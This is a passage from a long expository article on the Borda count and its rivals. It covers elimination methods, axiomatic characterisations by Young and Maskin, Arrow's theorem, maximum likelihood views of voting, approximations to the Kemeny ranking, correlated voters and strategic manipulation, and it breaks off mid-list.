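Making first place worth more partly solves the problem. Baseball's Most Valuable Player ballots give 14 points for first place, then 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Fox and Bruyns test a scale that doubles the points at each step, so that six candidates get 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. By the same worst-case calculation as before, a candidate is then sure to win with about 66% of first preferences, compared with 83% under the ordinary Borda count. But the example of the 81 voters shows that no scale of this kind can guarantee that a Condorcet winner wins.

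The economist Duncan Black proposed electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using the Borda count only if there isn't. His method elects A in both examples. If real elections are like those that Barbaro and Kurella studied, his method would almost never use the Borda count.

In 1882, Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, published a method that uses Borda scores to eliminate candidates. It removes every candidate whose score is at or below the average, recalculates the scores among those left, and repeats until one remains. Some later descriptions remove only candidates strictly below the average. A Condorcet winner always scores above average and remains a Condorcet winner when other candidates are removed, so it survives every round. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, the average score is 81, so C is eliminated with 33 points, and A then beats B by 41 to 40. The University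 of Melbourne used Nanson's method until 1983.

Joseph Baldwin's version, which he set out in 1926, removes only the lowest scorer in each round. It can't eliminate a Condorcet winner either, because a Condorcet winner's score is always above average and so can't be the lowest. Both methods need only one table of one-to-one results, with no recount of the ballots after each elimination, because each new score is the sum of a candidate's votes against the remaining rivals.

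All three methods lack the cancellation that Saari values. Under each one, his group of 48 voters elects B on its own and the other 33 voters produce a three-way tie, but all 81 together elect A. The Borda count elects B both among the 48 and among all 81.

Nanson's and Baldwin's methods also give up monotonicity, the property that moving a candidate up on some ballots, with nothing else changed, can never make that candidate lose. The Borda count has this property because moving up adds to a candidate's points and never adds to a rival's. Here is how it fails under Baldwin's method, with 17 voters:

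| Ranking | Voters before | Voters after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A B C | 5 | 7 |
| B C A | 4 | 4 |
| C A B | 6 | 6 |
| B A C | 2 | 0 |

At first, A has 18 points, B 17 and C 16. Baldwin's method removes C, and A beats B by 11 to 6. Then the last two voters move A from second place to first. A now has 20 points, B 15 and C 16, so the method removes B instead, and A loses to C by 10 to 7 despite having gained support.

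On the second set of ballots, Nanson's method still elects A because B and C both score below the average of 17 and are eliminated together. With more candidates, it can fail in the same way.

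## Which principles single out the Borda count?

Borda defended his points with a direct argument about what a ballot reveals. Later theorists instead listed principles, or axioms, that a fair rule should satisfy, and proved that only the Borda count satisfies all of them. Such a proof supports the Borda count only if the axioms are sound, and critics have found reasons to doubt several of them.

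### Borda's argument for equal steps

Borda argued that a ballot ranking A, B, C gives no reason to place B nearer to A than to C, so the gap between A and B should count the same as the gap between B and C. He applied the same reasoning to longer ballots and used the same gaps for every voter.

This assumes that differences in merit have sizes that one can add up across voters, and that two steps of unknown size should count as equal. The political scientist Alfred De Grazia rejected the second assumption in *Mathematical derivation of an election system*. He objected that the ballot gives no reason to place B exactly halfway between A and C either. He suggested that one could use evidence about how strongly voters feel to set the points.

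Such evidence might well favour unequal steps. If a voter's ratings of three candidates are drawn uniformly from some range, the gap between first and second is the same on average as the gap between second and third. But if most candidates are mediocre and a few are outstanding, the first gap tends to be larger. It is twice as large on average when the ratings follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of that situation.

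### Young's four axioms

H. Peyton Young published the best-known axioms for the Borda count in 1974. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) states them for rules that take the ballots of any finite group of voters and return one or more winners.

- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all candidates alike. If every voter swaps the names A and B on the ballot, A and B swap places in the result.
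- **Consistency:** if two separate groups vote and some candidates win in both, then exactly those candidates win when the groups vote together.
- **Faithfulness:** if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- **Cancellation:** if every one-to-one comparison is a tie, all the candidates tie.

The Borda count satisfies all four principles. It is neutral because points depend only on position, consistent because the totals from two groups of voters can be added together, and faithful because first place earns the most points. It satisfies cancellation because a candidate's Borda score is the sum of their votes in one-to-one contests, so all candidates have the same score if every contest is tied.

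Young proved that no other rule satisfies all of these principles. His general proof relies partly on graph theory, but a short argument is enough for three candidates.

1. Only the margins in one-to-one contests matter. If all the contests within a group are tied, cancellation makes every candidate a winner there, so by consistency, adding that group to another electorate leaves its winners unchanged. Now take two electorates P and Q with the same margins, and let R be P with every ballot reversed. The contests are all tied in P and R together, and also in Q and R together. The combined electorate of P, Q and R therefore has the same winners as Q, and also the same winners as P.
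2. Cycles don't matter. If three voters rank ABC, BCA and CAB, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots, so neutrality requires a three-way tie. Adding such a group never changes the winners. With three candidates, two electorates with the same symmetric Borda scores (votes for minus votes against) differ in their margins only by such cycles, so they have the same winners.
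3. Two voters who rank A first, one ABC and one ACB, elect A. Two voters who rank C last, one ABC and one BAC, elect both A and B. If C were among their winners, adding a CAB voter and a CBA voter would make C the only winner, by consistency. But every contest among those four voters is tied, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. C therefore loses, and A and B both win because the two ballots treat them alike.
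4. Copying an electorate several times doesn't change its winners. With enough copies, its symmetric scores match those of a mix of such pairs, some ranking the top scorer first and others ranking the lowest scorer last. The top scorer wins in every pair, and so wins overall. If two candidates share the top score, the mix contains only pairs that rank the third candidate last, and both win.

Borda's 21 electors illustrate the last step. Their symmetric scores are −10 for A, 0 for B and +10 for C, so six copies of the electorate give −60, 0 and +60. Ten pairs that rank C first and ten pairs that rank A last together give the same scores. The first ten pairs elect C and the other ten elect both B and C, so C wins.

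Young did not have to assume *anonymity*, the requirement that the result must not depend on who cast which ballot. Anonymity follows from the other axioms, since swapping ballots between voters doesn't change the margins.

Other rules fail at least one axiom. If one voter ranks the candidates ABC and another ranks them CBA, every pairwise contest is a tie, but plurality elects A and C without B, which violates cancellation. Copeland's rule violates consistency on Condorcet's 81 ballots. B wins among 48 of the voters and all three candidates tie among the other 33, but A wins overall. A rule that elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score fails only faithfulness.

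Similar axioms also single out Borda-based rules that produce other kinds of result. Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, studied rules that rank all the candidates, and replaced faithfulness with monotonicity. Their result holds even if individual voters have cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, studied rules that divide candidates into approved and disapproved. Axioms close to Young's single out the rule that approves candidates with above-average Borda scores and disapproves those with below-average scores. Nanson's method also uses the average Borda score as its cutoff.

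### From consistency to points

In 1975, Young proved a broader theorem from axioms that don't involve points. Any rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and consistency is a positional rule, possibly with further sets of points to break ties.

The reason is geometric. As in the calculations of Condorcet efficiency, an electorate can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. Consistency means that if the group ranks A above B at two points, it also does so at every point between them. The region where A is ahead therefore has no dents, and neither does the region where B is ahead, so a flat boundary separates them. This boundary has a linear equation, which anonymity and neutrality turn into a comparison of point totals.

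*Continuity* excludes the extra tie-breaks. Suppose a rule ranks candidates by first places and breaks ties by second places. If 100 voters rank ABC and 99 rank BCA, A finishes ahead of B, and the same happens in larger electorates where the first group leads by one voter. But if the two groups are equal, B finishes ahead because it has second places and A has none. Continuity forbids this reversal by requiring that if A is at least level with B in electorates that come ever closer to a given one, A is at least level with B in that one too.

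Any choice among the positional rules requires a further principle. Merlin describes several, and they lead to different rules.

| Added principle | Resulting rule | Proved by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Condorcet loser never wins | Borda count | Smith; Fishburn and Gehrlein |
| A candidate with a majority of first preferences always wins | Plurality | Lepelley |
| Removing a candidate whom every voter ranks below some particular rival never changes the winners | Plurality | Richelson; Ching |
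| Moving up never hurts a winner, and a voter can't make a winner lose by reordering only the candidates above it | Fewest last places wins | Barberà and Dutta |

With three or more candidates, then, no positional rule can both prevent a Condorcet loser from winning and guarantee that a majority favourite wins. Anyone who accepts consistency has to choose between the two. The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, but it can still rank one second, and it can rank a Condorcet winner second to last.

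### Arrow's theorem and irrelevant alternatives

The economist Kenneth Arrow had started this kind of study in 1950 with a negative result. He considered rules that turn any profile into a group ranking of all the candidates, with ties allowed, and imposed four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a ranking for every possible profile.
- **Pareto principle:** if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
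- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's preferences always decide the group ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** the group's ordering of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule satisfies all four. Most familiar rules satisfy the first three and violate IIA. Deciding each pair of candidates by majority vote satisfies IIA, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, so it fails the first condition.

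The usual argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who can't win but change who does. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives an invented example with three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% instead rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich wins with 60%. IIA requires the group to order Trump and Kasich the same way in any two profiles where no voter's preference between them differs. The 25% move Trump from last to second but still prefer Kasich to him, so plurality violates IIA when it reverses the order of the two.

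The Borda count violates IIA too. In another of Maskin's examples, 45% of voters rank the candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. The 45% then move z to last place, making their ballots x, y, z. With 100 voters and 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, the totals are as follows.

| Candidate | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 245 | 245 |
| y | 210 | 255 |
| z | 145 | 100 |

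At first x leads y by 35 points. After the change y leads x by 10, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

### Maskin's weaker condition

The economist Maskin argues that IIA is too strict because it prevents a rule from considering how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. He proposes *modified IIA*, which requires the group to order x and y the same way in two profiles if each voter orders them the same way in both and ranks the same number of candidates between them in both.

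The Borda count satisfies this condition because the difference in points between x and y on a ballot is one more than the number of candidates between them. Plurality still fails it. In the primary election example, the 25% group doesn't rank Rubio between Kasich and Trump either before or after the change, yet the order of Kasich and Trump in the result reverses. Instant-runoff voting fails in a similar example, with the sizes of the 25% and 35% groups swapped.

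Maskin justifies the exception for candidates in between with a probability argument. An observer who knows nothing about the candidates would regard every assignment of a voter's ratings to them as equally likely, an assumption called *exchangeability*. Suppose a voter prefers x to y and gives the three candidates ratings r, t and s, from highest to lowest. If z is between x and y, x is ahead of y by r − s. If z is last, the gap is only r − t, and if z is first, it is t − s. Exchangeability makes these three arrangements equally likely for any set of ratings, so the expected gap is larger when z is in between.

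With three candidates, we can calculate how much larger. The gaps r − t and t − s add up to r − s, so their average is half of r − s. On average, a voter who ranks z between x and y therefore has twice as strong a preference between x and y as a voter who doesn't. The Borda count matches this by separating x and y by two points in the first case and one in the second. With four or more candidates, the ratio of preference strengths depends on how the ratings are distributed.

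The observer can't tell whether the gap is larger with z above both candidates or below both, because that also depends on the distribution, as in the exponential example. Modified IIA treats the two cases alike, so it excludes rules that give extra weight to the top of the ballot, even where there is good evidence for that weighting.

### His theorem

Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule for ranking candidates that satisfies continuity, unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and two further conditions:

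- **Positive responsiveness:** if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x can't fall relative to y in the group ranking. If the two were tied and some voters switch from preferring y to preferring x, x moves ahead.
- **Ranking consistency:** if several separate groups all produce the same ranking, with no ties, then the candidate at the top of that ranking also comes top when the groups vote together.

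These conditions imply the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship. Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's consistency, since it applies only when the groups agree on the entire ranking. Instant-runoff voting and Copeland's rule satisfy it. Maskin points out that standard voting rules also satisfy nearly all his other conditions, so modified IIA is the one that distinguishes the Borda count from them.

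A special case shows where the points come from. Suppose voters can submit only the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, and one-third of them choose each. By symmetry, x and y must tie, because otherwise the group ranking would be cyclic. Two-thirds of these voters rank x one place above y, and one-third rank y two places above x. Under modified IIA, it doesn't matter how the two-thirds divide between xyz and zxy. By positive responsiveness, x moves ahead if their share rises above two-thirds, and y moves ahead if it falls below. One voter who puts y two places ahead therefore offsets exactly two who put x one place ahead, just as in a Borda count. Together, Maskin's axioms determine how to weigh one voter's strength of preference against another's, although none of them refers to such comparisons.

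To extend the proof to all ballots, Maskin splits any electorate in which x and y have equal Borda scores into groups where symmetry requires a tie. He then uses ranking consistency and continuity to show that x and y also tie in the whole electorate.

His theorem assumes that voters rank all the candidates without ties. He conjectures that if voters may rank candidates as equal, suitably adapted axioms would lead to tied candidates sharing their points equally, as in the averaging convention described earlier. He reports that Kim proved this for three candidates in 2023. It's still unclear whether similar axioms single out the Borda count in general when a rule only has to choose a winner.

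### Three candidates or more, and finite electorates

With three candidates, Maskin's theorem does not hold without ranking consistency. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructed a rule other than Borda that satisfies all of Maskin's other conditions. It groups ABC, BCA and CAB ballots into one family and ACB, CBA and BAC ballots into another. It multiplies the Borda points from each family by 2 plus that family's share of the voters, so ballots in the larger family count for more.

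This rule can reverse a Borda result. In Gendler's example with 31 voters, 19 rank A one place above B, 8 rank B two places above A, and 4 rank B one place above A. Under the Borda count, B leads A by one point, because (8 × 2) + 4 = 20 and A gains only 19. The groups of 19 and 8 voters belong to the same family, which gives A a lead of 3 points with a weight of 2 + 27/31, or about 2.87. The other 4 voters give B a lead of 4 points with a weight of about 2.13. A's weighted lead is about 8.61 and B's is about 8.52, so A finishes ahead of B.

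The rule satisfies modified IIA because the gap between A and B on a ballot determines the ballot's family. For example, A is one place above B only in ABC and CAB, which belong to the same family. With four candidates, the gap no longer determines the family.

Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proved that with four or more candidates and a finite electorate, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality. They are the Borda count, the Borda count with its ranking reversed, and the rule under which all candidates always tie. Adding the Pareto principle leaves only the Borda count. For infinite electorates, the theorem also needs a technical condition to exclude some pathological rules, but the Pareto principle implies that condition.

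For elections with at least four candidates, this is a stronger argument for the Borda count than Maskin's because it doesn't assume continuity or any form of consistency. Modified IIA and equal treatment of voters and candidates are enough to rule out almost every other voting rule.

Maskin's proof requires infinitely many voters, so that their shares can vary smoothly and pass through exact ties. Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended his characterisation to finite electorates in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*. They replaced continuity with an axiom that limits how sensitive the group's decision can be to a small change in voters' preferences.

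### The fewest swaps to unanimity

Another principle is that the winner should be as close as possible to being everyone's first choice. Farkas and Nitzan showed in 1979 that the Borda winner needs the fewest swaps between neighbouring candidates to reach the top of every ballot. On a ballot with m candidates, the candidate in position r needs r − 1 swaps and earns m − r points, which add up to m − 1. Over n ballots, the number of swaps a candidate needs is therefore n(m − 1) minus its Borda score. For Borda's 21 electors, that is 16 swaps for C, 21 for B and 26 for A.

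This measure counts every swap equally, wherever it occurs on the ballot, so it already treats the steps between adjacent ranks as equal. Someone who thinks that moving a candidate from second to first matters more than moving one from last to second-last would have to give swaps different weights.

Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, used this principle to extend the Borda count to social ranking, which means judging individuals by the performance of the groups they belong to, such as players by their teams' results. In their example, three researchers have published papers, some of them jointly, in journals of three quality levels. Each author of a paper gets one point for every level below its journal's, so a paper in the best journal earns each of them 2 points. Alice gets 5 points in total, Bob 7 and Charlie 3.

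Suzuki and colleagues compare four plausible ways to define a Borda count for this problem. All four rank two individuals the same way if they belong to equally many groups and the groups are ranked without ties. Only the version in the example satisfies a form of consistency that involves merging two rankings level by level. Their theorem singles out this version with five axioms: this consistency, a form of continuity, neutrality, closeness to unanimity in the simple cases, and a condition that adding a group at the lowest level changes nothing. Under the last axiom, a researcher's rank does not change if they publish another paper in the worst journal.

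### Is a third candidate really irrelevant?

Condorcet's followers think the choice between two candidates should not depend on where voters place a third. Maskin answers that the third candidate's position is evidence of how strongly voters prefer one of the two to the other.

That evidence can be misleading. Suppose the 45% in his example read a damaging report about z and move z from second place to last. Their opinions of x and y haven't changed, yet x loses its lead. Maskin's probability argument doesn't prevent this, because it concerns what an observer should expect on average, not what any particular change means.

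The exchangeability assumption is also most convincing before anyone knows who the candidates are. Maskin defends it for a society that chooses its voting rule in advance. Once the candidates are known, an observer may have reason to treat them differently. If y and z are almost identical, a voter who ranks z between x and y probably doesn't prefer x to y any more strongly than one who ranks z last.

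Maskin also considers asking voters directly how strongly they feel. He objects that one can test a stated preference for x over y by offering the voter a choice between them, but no comparable test exists for its strength. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with two candidates. These are arguments for using rankings, but they don't make rank a good measure of strength. He acknowledges that some people think strength of preference has no place in political elections, though he considers it central to judging economic policies.

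Modified IIA also doesn't remove every effect of extra candidates. Maskin defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the order of two others by moving from the bottom of every ballot to the top of some. Such a move never puts the candidate between the other two, so it can't affect their order in a Borda count. Moving between them can change it, as z's position did in Maskin's example. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting*, a blog post about Maskin's theorem, says the Borda count is the only system that both measures strength of preference and avoids defects such as spoilers, but this is true only under Maskin's narrow definition of a spoiler.

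### Should a rule be consistent?

Young's consistency axiom is appealing because if both halves of a country elect x, it would be strange for the whole country to elect someone else. But Maskin considers the axiom very strong, because together with anonymity and neutrality it excludes every rule that isn't positional. Anyone who accepts all three must therefore reject instant-runoff voting and Condorcet's principle before considering their other merits.

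Majoritarians can object to consistency most easily when one group's vote is tied, because consistency then gives that group no influence on the result. Their reply to Saari about the 33 balanced ballots among Condorcet's 81 applies here too.

Consistency can also apply to whole rankings instead of winners. The Kemeny ranking, which disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs of candidates, satisfies this version and still always puts a Condorcet winner first. The Kemeny rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB for those 33 voters, and BAC for the other 48. The two groups have no Kemeny ranking in common, so this version does not restrict the combined result, and A can win.

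## Is the Borda winner the candidate most likely to be best?

Suppose one candidate is the best, and the voters are trying to identify it. If they are only slightly better than guessing, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be best. If they are more reliable, the candidate at the top of the Kemeny ranking is most likely to be best. Both results assume that voters make mistakes independently.

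### Votes as interests and votes as evidence

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) distinguish two views of voting in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, first presented in 2005. On one view, voters want different things, and voting is a way to reach a compromise. The dispute over whether a majority should get its first choice belongs mostly to this view. On the other view, some candidates are better than others regardless of anyone's preferences, and each ballot is imperfect evidence about which ones are better.

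The second view suits a panel of doctors ranking possible diagnoses. It also suits classifiers, because a program that assigns labels has no interests to satisfy and each label is either right or wrong. On this view, the best rule is the one that most often finds the right answer, and which rule does so depends on the kinds of mistakes voters make.

### Condorcet's noise model

Condorcet assumed that a true ranking exists and that each voter orders each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half. He also assumed that mistakes are independent between voters and between pairs, so a single voter's preferences can form a cycle. A variant for ranked ballots, the Mallows model, discards any cyclic ballot and draws it again.

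To find the likeliest true ranking, take each possible ranking in turn and ask how probable the actual ballots would be if it were true. Every vote on a pair that agrees with the ranking contributes a factor of p, and every vote that disagrees contributes 1 − p. One more disagreement therefore multiplies the probability by

γ = (1 − p)/p,

which is less than 1. If p is 0.6, for example, γ is 2/3. The likeliest ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements, for any p above one half, and that is the Kemeny ranking. Young published this result in 1988.

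### The likeliest best candidate

A candidate's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. The candidate with the largest sum isn't always the one at the top of the likeliest ranking. Young showed that when p, the probability that a voter ranks a pair of candidates correctly, is close to one half, the Borda winner has the largest sum.

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, give a proof that also covers choosing several candidates. If p is close to one half, γ is close to 1, so we can write γ = 1 − ε. A ranking with d disagreements then has a probability roughly proportional to 1 − dε. The candidate most likely to be best is therefore the one for which the rankings that put it first have the fewest disagreements on average.

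Every ranking that puts x first disagrees with all of the n(m − 1) − B(x) votes cast against x. Across these rankings, each pair of candidates that doesn't include x appears in each order equally often, so it adds n/2 disagreements on average, whichever candidate x is. The average number of disagreements is therefore lowest for the candidate with the highest Borda score.

In Condorcet's example of 81 ballots, A beats B by one vote but B wins the Borda count. The table shows what happens in this example as p rises, if all six rankings were equally likely before the vote.

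| True ranking | Disagreements | Probability at p = 0.51 | Probability at p = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C | 73 | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| A C B | 130 | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| B A C | 74 | 41.6% | 40.0% |
| B C A | 113 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| C A B | 169 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| C B A | 170 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

At p = 0.51, ABC is the most likely ranking, but B is slightly more likely than A to be best, at about 50% against 48%. This is because the ranking BCA adds more to B's chance than ACB adds to A's. At p = 0.6, BCA and ACB have almost no probability, and A is more likely to be best, at 60% against 40%. At p = 0.9, A's chance is 90%, and as p approaches 1, the probability of the Kemeny ranking also approaches 1.

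The switch from B to A happens at p ≈ 0.515, so "close to one half" can mean within about 0.015 of it. With more voters, the rankings differ more in their number of disagreements with the voters, and the Kemeny ranking dominates at a lower p. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues is stricter still, requiring 1 − γ to be below 2^−450 with ten voters and ten candidates.

Their simulations are more encouraging for the Borda count. With ten voters, ten candidates and p = 0.55, it found the best candidate far more often than plurality, Copeland's rule or the top of the Kemeny ranking, and almost as often as the best possible method. At p = 0.6 its lead was smaller because most of the rules were very accurate.

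A scientific game called EteRNA prompted this work. Its players vote on designs for RNA molecules, and a laboratory can build only a few of them each week. When the votes are very noisy, the k designs with the highest Borda scores are the set most likely to include the best design, and also the set most likely to be the true top k. If the order within the top k matters too, one scores each proposed order by adding the designs' Borda scores and subtracting the number of votes that contradict that order. This rule is the Borda count when k is 1 and the Kemeny rule when k covers all the designs.

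### Which mistakes would justify a Borda count?

Conitzer and Sandholm started instead from familiar voting rules and asked, for each rule, whether some pattern of voter mistakes would make its result the one most likely to be correct. They considered only patterns in which ballots are independent, given the truth, and all follow the same probabilities.

Every positional rule passes this test, whether the aim is to find the best candidate or the full ranking. For the Borda count, the chance that a voter puts the best candidate in a given position must fall by the same factor with each step down. If it halves each time and there are three candidates, voters put the best one first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Multiplying these probabilities across ballots gives 2 to the power of the candidate's Borda score, times a constant, so the candidate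 with the highest score is the most likely to be best.

The same construction makes plurality optimal if voters who don't rank the best candidate first are as likely to rank it last as second. This assumption seems less plausible for voters with any knowledge of the subject, though the exact halving is also a strong assumption. If past results show how often the right answer lands in each position, one can use the logarithms of those frequencies as points. They match Borda's points only if the frequencies fall by a constant ratio from each position to the next.

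Copeland's rule fails the test for both aims, and instant-runoff voting fails it for finding a single winner. The reason is close to Young's consistency axiom. With independent ballots, if A is the likeliest winner given one group's votes and also given another's, A must be the likeliest given both. Instant-runoff voting can break this requirement:

| Ranking | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
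| A B C | 4 | 0 |
| A C B | 0 | 4 |
| B A C | 6 | 3 |
| C A B | 3 | 6 |

A wins by 7 to 6 in each group after the weakest candidate drops out. In the combined vote, A has 8 first preferences and B and C have 9 each, so A is eliminated first.

Without the requirement of independence, every voting rule would pass the test, because one could assume that voters never produce a profile on which the rule gets the answer wrong.

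Condorcet's model also treats all pairs as equally hard to order, although people are more likely to confuse two similar candidates than a very good one and a very bad one. Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, lets accuracy grow with the distance between two candidates in the true ranking. Suppose the odds of ordering neighbours correctly are 1.5 to 1, and each further step multiplies the odds by 1.5. Voters then order neighbours correctly 60% of the time, candidates two places apart 69% of the time and candidates three places apart 77% of the time. Under this pattern, the Borda ranking is the most likely full ranking, whatever the starting odds. This is because swapping two neighbours in a proposed ranking changes the logarithm of its likelihood in proportion to the difference between their Borda scores.

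On Condorcet's 81 ballots, Truchon's model makes BAC the most likely ranking, while Condorcet's makes it ABC. Neither model is right in general. Truchon's has the more realistic premise, but it assumes that voters' accuracy depends on candidates' places in the ranking, so it treats two nearly identical candidates as being as easy to tell apart as any other adjacent pair.

### A cheap substitute for the Kemeny ranking

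The Kemeny ranking is harder to compute than the Borda count, which needs only addition and sorting. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Some algorithms avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard even with four ballots, so no algorithm can solve every case in reasonable time unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. In *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology*, Valle, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2025) wanted a consensus ordering of the colours in an image, but found the exact calculation prohibitive for long lists and trained a neural network to approximate it.

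The Borda count solves a similar problem exactly. Sorting by average rank minimises the sum of squared differences between each candidate's place in the result and its place on each ballot, rather than the number of disagreements. When the squares are expanded, the only part that depends on the proposed ranking is a negative multiple of the sum of each candidate's proposed rank times its average rank. The total is therefore smallest when that sum is largest, which happens when both ranks run in the same order. On the 81 ballots, ABC has fewer disagreements than BAC (73 to 74), but BAC has the smaller sum of squared differences (172 to 188).

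The Borda ranking is also a maximum likelihood estimate under the model used in *MSmix* (2024), which describes software for grouping voters with similar rankings. In this model, a ballot becomes exponentially less likely as its squared distance from the true ranking grows. The most likely true ranking therefore orders candidates by average rank, as the Borda count does.

Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that a Borda ranking never has more than five times as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. Their proof compares each candidate's place in a ranking, counted from 0, with the average number of rivals above it on the ballots. The ranking's displacement is the total of these gaps.

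1. A ranking's displacement is at most twice its number of disagreements.
2. The Borda ranking has the smallest displacement of any ranking, because it sorts candidates by exactly this average.
3. The numbers of disagreements of two rankings differ by at most the total distance between the candidates' places in them.

By the third step, the Borda ranking's extra disagreements are at most its distance from the Kemeny ranking. That distance is at most the sum of the two displacements. By the first two steps, each displacement is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's disagreements. The Borda ranking therefore has at most four times as many extra disagreements as the Kemeny ranking has disagreements, and at most five times as many in total.

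A factor of five is a weak guarantee. Choosing the ballot that disagrees least with the others guarantees a factor of two. Coppersmith and colleagues also found cases that come arbitrarily close to five, but these are sports tournaments in which each pair plays once and the results contain cycles. Complete ballots can't produce such results, because every voter would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The worst-case ratio for ballots may therefore be below five. On Condorcet's 81 ballots, the ratio is only 74 to 73.

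### How many comparisons does it take?

Borda scores can be estimated without asking voters for full rankings. With n voters and m candidates, a candidate's Borda score divided by n(m − 1) is the probability that a random voter prefers it to a random rival. We can therefore estimate it by asking random voters to compare random pairs and recording the share of comparisons each candidate wins. The standard error of that share after t independent comparisons is at most 1/(2√t), or 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 2.5 for 400. If the gap between two candidates is half as large, it therefore takes four times as many comparisons to tell them apart.

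Shah and Wainwright (2015) proved in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that counting wins this way is as efficient as any method, up to a constant factor. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) extends the error bounds to voters who each rank a few candidates at a time.

An adaptive method can choose each comparison based on earlier answers and spend most of its effort on close calls. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, designed one that uses the fewest possible comparisons as the permitted error rate approaches zero, provided that hidden quality scores determine who wins. But the gain can be small in practice. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) estimated Borda scores from between 8 and 256 comparisons on two datasets and checked them against estimates from 4,096.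 An adaptive method was barely more accurate than plain counting, which ran faster because it could make all its comparisons at once.

Comparisons from new people improve estimates of Borda scores more than extra comparisons from the same people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an error bound for Borda scores when each of n users judges d pairs. Raising d tightens the bound only up to a point, because one user's answers all reflect the same preferences. After that, only adding users helps.

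In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues studied a different source of noise, the errors software makes when predicting how each person would vote. They proved that the Borda winner is likely to stay the same despite these errors, while rules that always follow a consistent set of majority results lack this protection. On the 81 ballots, one changed vote between A and B would reverse the majority, but B leads the Borda count by 8 points.

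### Voters who copy each other

All these results treat each ballot as new evidence. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates ABC and another ranks them BCA. B wins the Borda count with 3 points, against 2 for A and 1 for C. If two more voters copy the first ballot without looking at the candidates, A wins by 6 points to 5 because the first voter's opinion is counted three times, even though the copies add no evidence.

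Copying also makes the votes of those who don't copy less useful. Three independent voters who each order a pair correctly 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. If the second always copies the first, those two outvote the third whenever the third disagrees, and accuracy falls to 60%.

Partial dependence has a similar effect. Suppose that the errors in n voters' ranks for a candidate are equally large on average, and that every two voters' errors have correlation ρ. The average rank is then only as precise as one from

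n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 voters are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than ten. Classifiers trained on the same data often share mistakes in this way.

Even sensible voters can end up copying each other. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) studies voters who judge a pair one after another, where each has a private impression and sees all earlier answers. Once one answer leads by two, the earlier answers outweigh any single impression, so every later voter rationally repeats the leading answer. The pair settles on the correct order with probability 1/(1 + γ²), which is 69% when p is 0.6. However many people take part, this is only slightly better than a majority of five independent voters. A majority of 101 independent voters would be right about 98% of the time.

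This kind of copying does less damage when voters consider each pair separately, because the group's mistake on one pair is then independent of its mistakes on others, whereas a voter who copies a whole ballot repeats all its mistakes. Haddadan and Gao proved that combining the answers the group settles on for all pairs can still produce a short list that very probably contains the best candidates. The list can be even shorter if a few voters ignore earlier answers.

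## How can voters manipulate a Borda count?

The simplest way for voters to manipulate a Borda count is to rank their favourite's strongest rival last, which supposedly prompted Borda's remark about honest men. In a close election, a few voters can change the winner this way. If nearly everyone tries it, the winner can be a candidate whom almost all of them actually like least.

### No reasonable rule prevents manipulation

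In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this weakness isn't peculiar to the Borda count. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state their theorem for rules that accept every possible ranking of three or more candidates and always choose a single winner. Any such rule has at least one of these properties:

- **Dictatorial:** one particular voter's first choice always wins.
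- **Imposing:** at least one candidate can't win, whatever the ballots are.
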